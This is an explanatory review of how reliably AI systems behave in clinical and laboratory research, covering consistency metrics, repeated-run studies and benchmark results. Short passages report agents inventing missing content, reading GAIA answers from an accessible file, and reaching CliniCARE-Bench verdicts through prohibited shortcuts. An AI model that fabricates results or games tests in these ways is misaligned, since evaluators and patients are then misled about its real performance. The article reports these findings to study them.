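# Reliability of AI systems in scientific and medical research: from demonstration to dependable use

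## What reliability means in a clinic or a laboratory

An AI system is reliable to the degree that people can depend on how it behaves. A reliable system gives the same result for the same case each time, maintains its performance when circumstances change in ways that should not matter, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and does limited damage when it fails. Developers usually report accuracy, which is a separate property: the share of cases a system gets right.

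To demonstrate a system that summarises patients' records, its developer might pick ten complete, well-ordered records, run the system once on each, and give a doctor plenty of time to check the summaries against the originals. In a hospital, the system has to summarise every patient's records, including those of a patient whose notes come from three clinics and disagree about a penicillin allergy. The doctor has a few minutes to read that summary before prescribing. A laboratory tool goes through much the same change, from analysing a clean file that its developer knows well to analysing files with missing values and columns in the wrong units, for a student who will plan the next experiment around the results.

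The gap also exists outside hospitals and laboratories. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that current tests of AI often fail to predict real-world performance. More than one hundred experts contributed to the report.

### The systems and the tests

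A large language model (LLM) is trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can therefore give different answers to an identically worded question, as Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Turning it down to zero removes most of the randomness, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in computer arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's servers among the sources that remain.

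An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a code interpreter or a hospital's record system. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so an early error can affect many later steps.

Predictive risk models are older and narrower. They take a fixed set of measurements, such as age, blood pressure and some laboratory values, and return a score, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate within a day. Most involve no randomness, so the same inputs always give the same score. Their problems come from changes in the setting in which they are used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that a device's performance can fall after release because of changes in the patients, the pattern of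 disease or the data reaching the model.

Developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or a scoring rule. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, consists of questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Shyr and colleagues compared these questions with the records of patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health. An exam question describes a typical case and has a single best answer, whereas the network's patients arrive with incomplete information, atypical findings and some symptoms unrelated to the eventual diagnosis. A high score on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that a system can diagnose such patients.

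### Accuracy and the four parts of reliability

Accuracy is an average over cases and runs, so it depends heavily on which cases are included. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, two phone apps look for skin disease with the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor in quality. That app will probably score higher, because many of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. The patients in those photographs get no answer and are not counted in the accuracy figure.

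Even with a fair set of cases, the average leaves out a good deal. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their work at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often a system fails, from reliability, which concerns how it fails. They and their colleagues divide reliability into four parts.

Consistency means giving the same result when the same input runs again. A triage tool is inconsistent if it rates one description of chest pain as urgent in the morning and routine in the afternoon. An agent is inconsistent if it analyses the same data file twice, drops the outliers only the first time, and finds an effect in only one of the analyses. Rabanser and colleagues also look at whether the system takes the same route to its result and uses similar amounts of time and money. The route matters more in a laboratory than it might elsewhere, because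 a scientist has to write down the method. Shyr and colleagues accept that doctors also disagree with one another, but see a difference in the clinician's ability to explain the reasoning behind a divergent opinion. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

A robust system keeps its performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. If one nurse writes "short of breath" and another writes "dyspnoea", a medical system should treat the two notes alike. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent that gathers information from the web and whose search service returns an error halfway through the task. A robust agent tries again, switches to another search engine if that fails, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle agent may mistake the error for an empty result and report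 "no results found", or invent the missing content. In a literature review, a false report of "no results found" would imply that nobody has studied the question.

Predictability measures how well users can tell from a system's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. It has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches results, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores can't help users decide which cases to check. A hospital that lets software read the clear scans and sends the doubtful ones to a radiologist depends on discrimination, because the scheme only works if the scans the software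 would misread are among the doubtful ones. A chemist who can synthesise only twenty of a thousand proposed compounds also depends on discrimination to choose which ones to make.

The last part of reliability is the bounded severity of failures, which the Princeton group calls safety, using the word in a deliberately narrow sense. A discharge letter that misspells the surgeon's name and one that multiplies a dose by ten each count as one error, as do a mislabeled graph and a command that overwrites the only copy of the raw data. Rabanser and colleagues score how often a system breaks its stated constraints and how severe the breaches are. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the most important failures. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

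Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still matters as accuracy rises, because two imperfect systems with equal accuracy can differ in ways that decide whether anyone should use them. If a system always fails on the same group of tasks, its users can learn to keep those tasks away from it, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. The consistent system is safer only if somebody has found the pattern, and until then it may fail the same group of patients every day. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They guess, without deriving the figures, that reliability would stop being a separate concern for unsupervised, high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

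Another objection is that some users do not want all four parts of reliability. A research group looking for new hypotheses may prefer a system that suggests something different on each run. This seems right, and it means that reliability requirements have to be set for each use rather than for a model in general.

### Where the ideas come from

Rabanser and colleagues took the four parts of reliability from fields where failures can kill people, after finding that these fields share the same concerns under different names. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. A car-safety standard covers situations in which every component works as designed but the sensors still give the vehicle misleading information. Nuclear engineers list the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation regulators set the tolerable frequency of a failure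 according to its consequences, and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Classical engineering also defines reliability more strictly than the four parts do. NIST's definition, taken from an international standard, is an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. To quantify this, an engineer needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that LLM agents lack all three, because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, it can receive almost any request, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore offer their scheme as a working substitute until the field can do better. The strict definition may still be usable for part of medicine, since a risk model that reads ten laboratory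 values in one hospital comes much closer to meeting these requirements than a general assistant does.

Measurement science has another pair of terms, repeatability and reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's international vocabulary, where the entry *measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects. Repeatability is precision under the conditions listed in *repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short time. Reproducibility is precision when places, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM asks whoever reports it to state what changed and what stayed the same.

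The FDA applies the terms repeatability and reproducibility to AI devices. If one nurse photographs the same mole three times with the same phone, the spread of the app's scores reflects repeatability. If a second nurse also photographs it with a second phone, the spread reflects reproducibility as well. Such a study is cheap because it doesn't require knowing whether the mole is cancerous, but for the same reason it cannot show that the app is right.

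For LLMs, Shyr and colleagues define repeatability as agreement between runs with the same model, prompt and settings, and reproducibility as agreement across several prompts chosen in advance. Their definition of reproducibility is narrower than the metrologists' because it doesn't involve a second hospital or a second system. The metrologists' requirement that measurements be repeated within a "short time" also matters for LLMs, because a company may update its model between runs. Runs from before and after an update don't test repeatability, even if the user enters the same prompt.

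The vocabularies conflict on one term, accuracy. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) treats precision as a component of accuracy. In AI research, accuracy usually means only the share of right answers, so a study can report it without repeating any runs.

### What is at stake in medicine and in science

In medicine, even rare errors matter if they are severe. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts 1,000 notes a day, and one note in 5,000 contains a dangerous mistake. The hospital would get such a note every five days on average, yet a test of 100 notes would find no dangerous mistakes about 98 times in 100. The same reasoning applies to any rare error, so a successful pilot can provide little evidence about the worst outcomes.

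Omissions are even harder to catch than false statements, because nothing on the page gives the reader a reason to doubt the summary. If a summary leaves out the patient's allergy, the doctor could discover the gap only by reading the full record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Human review is the usual answer to unreliable software, and Rabanser and colleagues accept less reliability from tools whose output a person checks before it takes effect. That makes sense when the reviewer can see the errors.

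Feedback is also often missing, so people who rely on an output may never learn that it was wrong. FDA notes that users may not notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, or when a device makes a prognosis, because one professional sees the prediction and another sees the patient later.

In science, the most harmful errors tend to be those that produce plausible results. An analysis that stops with an error message sets the work back an afternoon, but one that finishes and returns a wrong number of about the expected size can go into a figure, then a paper, then another team's dataset. Later users see the conclusion without the steps that led to it, and each reuse makes the original mistake harder to trace. Other teams may repeat the work and correct it, but a plausible result gives them little reason to try. The harm develops more slowly than in a clinic but spreads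 more widely.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice among the failures of current systems. It adds that agents may worsen these problems in both clinics and laboratories, because they act more autonomously and leave people less opportunity to intervene before harm occurs.

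### The kinds of evidence

No single type of study can show whether a system is reliable enough to use. The FDA already separates two questions for medical devices: whether the output matched the expected output, and whether a clinician with the device does at least as well as one without it. Reliability researchers ask several more. Their evidence ranges roughly from tightly controlled tests to observations of ordinary use, and evidence from ordinary use is not better in every way. An incident report, for example, describes a real event but seldom includes a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Remedies can be tested anywhere in this range.

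| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Can a system be accurate and still inconsistent, and by how much? | The size of the gap in a real system |
| Repeated runs | Does the same case get the same result each time? | Whether the result is right, unless someone also scores it |
| Altered inputs | Does the output hold steady under harmless changes and respond to important ones? | How often such changes occur in practice |
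| Long research tasks | Can an agent carry a piece of research through to a sound result? | How it does on other kinds of research |
| Validation on real records, including silent runs on live data while nobody acts on the output | Does performance hold in another hospital or a later year? | What people do with the output |
| Trials with clinicians and patients | Do people do better with the system than without it? | Rare harms, and habits that form over years |
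| Observation in everyday use | What happens once the system is routine? | What would have happened without it |
| Incident reports | Which failures occur that nobody thought to test for? | How common they are |

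## Why consistency and accuracy are different quantities

Two systems can be equally accurate but behave very differently when run again on the same inputs. Suppose two systems sort referral letters into urgent and routine. System A is right every time on 90% of letters and wrong every time on the other 10%. System B has a 90% chance of being right on any letter, and each run is independent of the last. Either system will score about 90% in a single test on a large set of letters. No real system is quite like A or B, but they are the most and least consistent that a system with 90% accuracy can be.

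### The measures and how they relate

Let p be the chance that a system gets a given case right on one run. For system A, p is 1 on most cases and 0 on the rest, while for system B it is 0.9 on all of them. Accuracy is the mean of p over the cases, so it doesn't show how p varies from case to case. Other measures average some function of p and partly reflect that variation.

Pass^k is the chance that all of k runs on a case succeed. It equals the mean of pᵏ over cases, where p is the chance that a single run on a given case succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for agents that deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, where the same request should get the same treatment every time. The paper contrasted it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which equals one minus the mean of (1−p)ᵏ. Programmers already used pass@k for code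 that they could check automatically.

Outcome consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues, is the mean of (2p−1)² across cases, where p is the system's probability of success on a case. A case scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Pairwise disagreement in correctness is the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong, which is the mean of 2p(1−p). Outcome consistency is one minus twice this number.

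| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mean of p | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | mean of p⁵ | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| pass@5 | 1 − mean of (1−p)⁵ | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Pairwise disagreement | mean of 2p(1−p) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Outcome consistency | mean of (2p−1)² | 1 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over five runs | mean chance that at least three of five runs are right | 0.90 | 0.991 |

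Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that one has to compute pass^k for each case before averaging. Raising the overall accuracy to the fifth power instead gives 0.59, which is correct for B but far too low for A. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) includes a proof that pass^k is at least the accuracy to the power k when the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the case. It is at most the accuracy itself, because pᵏ is never larger than p. An accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from 0.59 to 0.90.

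Real agents fall between A and B. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran one open coding agent ten times on each of 500 programming tasks and found an accuracy of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With the same accuracy, an agent like B, which is equally likely to solve every task, would have a pass^5 of about 0.5%, while an agent like A would score 34.4% on all three measures.

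A single run per case cannot tell A from B, however many cases there are. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, sets out the reason with an identity. If a is the accuracy, then

a(1−a) = variance of p between cases + mean of p(1−p).

At 90% accuracy the left side is 0.09. All of it comes from differences between cases for A, and from randomness within each case for B. One run per case gives only the total, so a developer has to run the test set at least twice to learn which kind of system it has. The share of cases on which both runs are right estimates the mean of p², which lets the developer split the total into its two parts.

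Estimates from a few runs need care because p can't be observed directly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and put the observed success rate into their formula. Five runs sometimes agree by luck, so system B would score about 0.71 on average under this procedure, rather than its true score of 0.64. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) points out that the standard estimate of pass^k is zero for any case with fewer than k successes. That benchmark therefore reports the observed success rate to the power k, which avoids the zeros but tends to be too high. Outcome consistency scores also depend on which version of the formula is used. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page on the Rabanser metrics, gives an older version in which a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 otherwise. Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected the formula, and scores from the two versions are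 not comparable.

### Errors that show up on rerunning, and errors that do not

If system B misreads a letter, a second run will get it right nine times in ten, so a hospital that runs every letter twice will catch most of B's errors when the two answers disagree. Taking the most common answer from five runs removes nearly all of them. Neither method helps with system A's errors, because A gives the same wrong answer each time.

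More generally, a majority vote helps on cases where p is above one half and does harm where p is below it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) has figures for an open model that judged whether coding agents had met the items on a checklist. On about a fifth of the items the model was wrong more often than right. A single judgement was correct on 10.5% of these items, and a vote over seven judgements on only 2.4%. The same nine runs served both to sort the items and to score the votes, which exaggerates the drop, but the direction is what the formula predicts. (Voting as a practical remedy comes up again with the other tests of remedies.)

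Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough for it to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that open models had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They also tested a well-known check that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The models are now old, and the trend with size may not hold for current ones. The check probably still fails, because agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones if a system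 repeats both equally consistently.

A's errors have the advantage that users can learn where they occur. If they all come from one clinic with unusual abbreviations, a hospital that discovers this can send that clinic's letters to a nurse, and A will be right on every letter it still handles. B's errors are not confined to any such group of letters.

The most direct way to find A's errors, however, is to test it on many different cases with known answers, since reruns won't reveal them. A second model may also help. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one model made self-consistent errors. The failures also need to share a recognisable pattern. If A failed on a tenth of letters without one, the hospital would know how many letters were wrong but not which ones.

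Some medical evidence suggests that consistency is a poor guide to correctness. Shyr and colleagues ran GPT-4 100 times on each of 518 licensing-exam questions under each of five prompts. Under four prompts, they found no statistically significant difference in repeatability between questions with right diagnoses and those with wrong ones. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the model's word-by-word probabilities were somewhat steadier on the questions it got right. The test is fairly weak because the repeatability scores covered whole answers rather than the final diagnosis, and the labels of right and wrong came from an earlier study's outputs.

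### How errors add up over many steps

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With a 95% chance at each step, it will do so 36% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step. Twenty steps is a modest number for a data analysis that involves reading files, converting units, excluding records, fitting several models and drawing the figures. With 100 steps and a 99% chance at each, the agent will finish without an error 37% of the time.

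This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of runs, and it also assumes independence. If some tasks are easy at every step and others are hard at every step, errors will cluster in the hard tasks and more runs will finish without errors. With an average of 99% per step, the share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 82% to 99%. The 82% figure is also too low if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that repairs half of them would finish about 90% of its 20-step tasks correctly. But if the 99% comes from short tasks and later steps are harder, 82% is too high.

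Early steps probably matter more than the simple product implies. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents word by word and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, then developed into different strategies. Long conversations can go wrong in the same way. Microsoft limited the length of conversations after its 2023 Bing Chat preview became erratic in extended sessions. Rabanser and colleagues read the limit as an admission that reliability fell as sessions went on.

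### How little a short demonstration proves

Suppose a developer shows a system succeeding on 20 cases in a row. A system that fails on 14% of cases would do this about one time in 20, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05, so the demonstration cannot rule out a 14% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Systems A and B, which fail on 10% of cases, would each pass it about one time in eight. The usual formula for the standard error does not help because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, it gives an uncertainty of exactly zero when every run succeeds, even though p may be less than 1.

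If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. To show that dangerous notes are rarer than the one in 5,000 of the hypothetical hospital described earlier, someone would have to check about 15,000 notes and find none dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 failure-free trials to show by this method.

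These have to be different cases. Running 150 cases 20 times each also makes 3,000 trials, but it says little about a system like A, whose failures depend on which cases are in the test. Milletarì and Kundu give the general formula. With M cases and N runs of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

(variance of p between cases + mean of p(1−p) / N) / M.

Running each case more times shrinks only the second term. With 100 cases and ten runs per case, the standard error is about one percentage point for B and three for A, and A's would stay at three even with a thousand runs per case. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

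All of this assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will be used on. If a developer picks the cases for a demonstration, that assumption fails and the calculation does not support even the 14% figure.

### High accuracy as a substitute for consistency

Rising accuracy might eventually make separate tests of consistency unnecessary, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The mathematics gives this objection some support. Liu's identity implies that the mean of p(1−p) is at most a(1−a), so mean pairwise disagreement in correctness is at most 2a(1−a). At 90% accuracy the limit is 18%, which B reaches. At 99% it is about 2%, and at 99.9% about 0.2%. If a hospital ran 1,000 letters twice through a system with 99.9% accuracy, it should expect at most about two letters to be right in one run and wrong in the other.

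Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. The second argument is less convincing for a hospital or laboratory, which has a fixed job to do and gains nothing from harder benchmarks elsewhere. If a system reaches 99.9% accuracy on a narrow task, the bound is reassuring.

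The bound applies to an average over cases, so a system with 99% accuracy can be always right on 98% of patients and answer at random for the other 2%, with half of those answers right. If those 2% share a rare disease, the system is useless for them. The bound also covers only one pair of runs, but the same system may process a chronically ill patient's results every month. At 99% accuracy, a system like B gets all twelve months right about 89% of the time.

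The bound also covers only whether an answer is right. Two wrong answers can differ from each other, although in the urgent-or-routine example each letter has only one possible wrong answer. A system could also reach right answers by different methods, or by bad ones. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agent systems investigate 750 cases built from real hospital records and answer questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking of the systems. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved at least one prohibited shortcut. A shortcut that works on the test cases may fail when the records look different.

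That last possibility is a matter of robustness. In the formula, a is the accuracy under the test conditions, so if a rephrased question or a new record format lowers it, the limit on disagreement rises. High accuracy therefore keeps average disagreement low only for the cases and conditions in which it was measured. It also does not indicate how severe the remaining errors are.

### Uses that call for variety

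Research groups looking for new hypotheses may want a different result on each run. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can give consistency whatever weight their work requires, including none. They note that users can adjust the balance between consistency and variety with the temperature setting, and that training a model too hard for consistency could stop it from exploring new strategies.

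Randomness can raise accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the open coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with otherwise identical settings. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference between a low temperature and 0, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

Variety in a system's answers is useful when the user can recognise the right one. Given five attempts, B gets at least one right answer on practically every case, while A still fails on one case in ten, so B is the better system for such a user. Yao and colleagues similarly described pass@k as a measure of discovery, suited to tasks with good means of verification, such as automatic tests of code. Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory is close to such a task if it takes an afternoon. If the test is a two-year trial, the number of wrong suggestions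 matters as much as the presence of a right one.

A system's outputs can vary in content without varying in quality. If it proposed five different hypotheses in five runs and all were sound, it would get the maximum score under (2p−1)², because the formula counts only success and failure. Most research groups probably want this combination from a hypothesis generator. But in the analysis that later tests the chosen hypothesis, which the same model often performs, a result that changes from run to run is a defect.

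## Experiments that run the same case many times

Researchers find out how close a real system is to system A or system B by giving it the same case several times and comparing the results. They have to decide how many runs to make, what to hold fixed between runs, and what counts as the same result. Studies differ on all three, so their figures are seldom directly comparable.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

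Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. Sampling has a larger effect when there are more acceptable ways to answer. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent two small open models the same prompts 20 times each. With sampling on, the models produced between 14 and 20 different texts when asked to choose a treatment or name the most urgent action. When asked to copy one laboratory value from a note, one model produced a single text and the other produced three.

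At temperature zero a model always takes the most likely token, and the same prompts then gave 20 identical texts on a computer that handled one request at a time. But commercial servers handle many requests together, which adds rounding as a second cause of variation.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from 1,000, it rounds away each 4 and ends with 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An LLM does an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order can change with the number of requests the server groups into a batch. The scores of the possible next tokens therefore shift very slightly with the amount of other traffic. The shift usually has no visible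 effect, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then bases the rest of its output on a different token. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) for this explanation.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reproduced the effect by sending one to three other requests alongside each test prompt. At temperature zero, four of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and random-seed setting stopped giving identical texts. Fixing the random seed, which makes a random process repeat itself, did not prevent this. The differences were small. On the question about a deteriorating patient, one model gave three versions that recommended the same action but differed on the type of shock. A hospital with a shared server therefore can't rely on temperature zero to give identical answers.

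Users of commercial products have even less control. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and Rabanser and colleagues note that providers don't let users set their temperature. On a public chat website, the company can also change the model or its hidden instructions without telling anyone, and a model that searches the web may find different pages on different days. A repeated test of such a product includes all the variation that a patient would encounter but doesn't separate its causes.

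### Two years of general-purpose agents

To see whether newer models are more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over the 24 months to mid-2026. Agents built on these models attempted each task five times. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, supplied 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other 26 were the airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after excluding 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

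Accuracy climbed steadily over the period. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, and the newest agents broke fewer constraints. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order, and their use of computing time was hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

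Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for individual agents. Adjusted for the small number of runs, these scores mean that two runs on the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. The most consistent agent solved 79% of tasks, and an agent with that accuracy and an equal chance of success on every task would have scored only about 0.47. The most consistent agent tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and when it failed a task once, a second run would also fail about four times in five.

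Whether consistency has stood still is debatable. The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, so the two measures are somewhat related. But the least accurate agent, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80, mainly because it nearly always fails.

The set-up may also hide some progress. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but had to leave reasoning models, which tend to be newer, on their providers' default settings. Newer models may therefore have been sampled more randomly than older ones, which would make them look less consistent by comparison.

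Flaws in a test can make agents look more consistent than they are. While preparing the final version, the Princeton team found that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file they had access to and in copies on the web. An agent that looks up an answer gets it right every time. The team also found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and five failures out of five count as perfect consistency. After fixing both problems, the team still found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

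Neither benchmark contains clinical or laboratory work, and the team used only one software framework for each. The results are a good reason to run such tests in medicine and science, but they don't measure reliability in either field.

### Medical questions asked again

Shyr and colleagues ran the most repeats. Their 100 runs of GPT-4 on each exam question, described earlier, were part of a larger experiment that also covered GPT-4o-mini, the very small open model Llama 3.2-1B and 90 rare-disease cases, and produced 912,000 answers. They measured variation in two ways. First, they used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between every pair of answers. Second, they scored the probabilities from which the tested model drew its tokens. The score is high when one token dominates at each step and low when several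 are about equally likely, so it can detect near-ties that happened not to change the text.

All three models varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions, which is surprising because the real cases are harder and less tidy. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a complicated patient history narrows what a model can say. GPT-4's answers were most consistent in meaning when the prompt asked it to reason with probabilities.

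These scores are difficult to turn into a clinical risk. Two long answers may summarise the patient in almost the same words but name different diagnoses, and their overall similarity score could still be high. A doctor would want to know how often the diagnosis changed.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) had doctors judge whether chatbots' advice changed when the same question was asked twice. They put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the public websites, once in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. A third of the questions described emergencies. Two respiratory physicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, first rated every answer separately. Reviewers then compared each model's two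 answers to a question side by side and called them clinically consistent if the patient would probably do the same thing after reading either one, even if the wording differed.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically consistent pairs | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Pairs with contradictory advice | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs with a major change in urgency | 2 | 5 | 8 |
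| Acceptable answers, first round (of 150) | 132 | 122 | 111 |
| Acceptable answers, second round (of 150) | 130 | 120 | 108 |
| Kappa for acceptability between rounds | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

A major change in urgency meant a difference of at least two steps on a five-step scale, or a switch between emergency care and home or routine care. ChatGPT-5.5 made such a change on two of 150 questions, and Grok 4.1 on about one in 19. A patient sees only one of the two answers and cannot know that the other would have been different.

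Some of the questions that got matching answers would probably have got a different one on a third or fourth attempt. The researchers deliberately included many emergencies, so the percentages do not apply to the usual mix of questions people ask a chatbot. The test is also looser than the metrologists' repeatability, because Xiao and colleagues could check only the model name on the screen, not whether the model had changed between rounds.

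### How a stable total hides changing answers

The number of acceptable answers in the table changed between rounds by only two for ChatGPT-5.5, two for Gemini 3.5 Flash and three for Grok 4.1. From these totals alone, the models would seem almost perfectly repeatable.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappas imply that roughly 7, 15 and 24 questions switched between acceptable and unacceptable, though no whole number of questions fits the published figures exactly. The switches in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other, as usually happens in an average. If system B sorted 150 letters twice, about 27 would change between right and wrong, but the number right would typically change by only about four.

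Chatrath and colleagues found the same pattern in CliniCARE-Bench, where each investigation ends in one of four verdicts. They ran each of five systems three times on 148 of the benchmark's cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across the three runs, but its verdict changed between runs on 22% of the cases.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each result is. Suppose that 100 answers are rated twice and six of the ratings change, three in each direction. If half the answers are acceptable, kappa is 0.88. If 95% are acceptable, kappa is only 0.37, although the two ratings agree for 94 of the 100 answers in both cases. A study should therefore report the percentage of agreement as well as kappa.

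Many medical studies report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than between runs, so system A would score 1 and system B would score 0. The ICC and kappa are almost equal on pass-or-fail results, but they can differ sharply when a researcher calculates the ICC from a count and kappa from the individual findings behind that count.

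For example, suppose a system checks the same 100 prescriptions every day, and each contains four problems. It always finds one problem in each of 50 prescriptions and three in each of the other 50, but which problems it finds varies at random. The counts are the same every day, so the ICC is 1, but kappa for the individual problems is only 0.25. A pharmacist should care more about kappa here, because finding a drug interaction does not make up for missing an overdose.

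Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, had five chatbots review 100 prescriptions from a competition twice, 24 hours apart, and reported intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between 0.82 and 0.95. Their main analysis used the number of problems found in each prescription. If they calculated the ICCs from the same counts, the high values don't show whether the chatbots found the same problems on both days.

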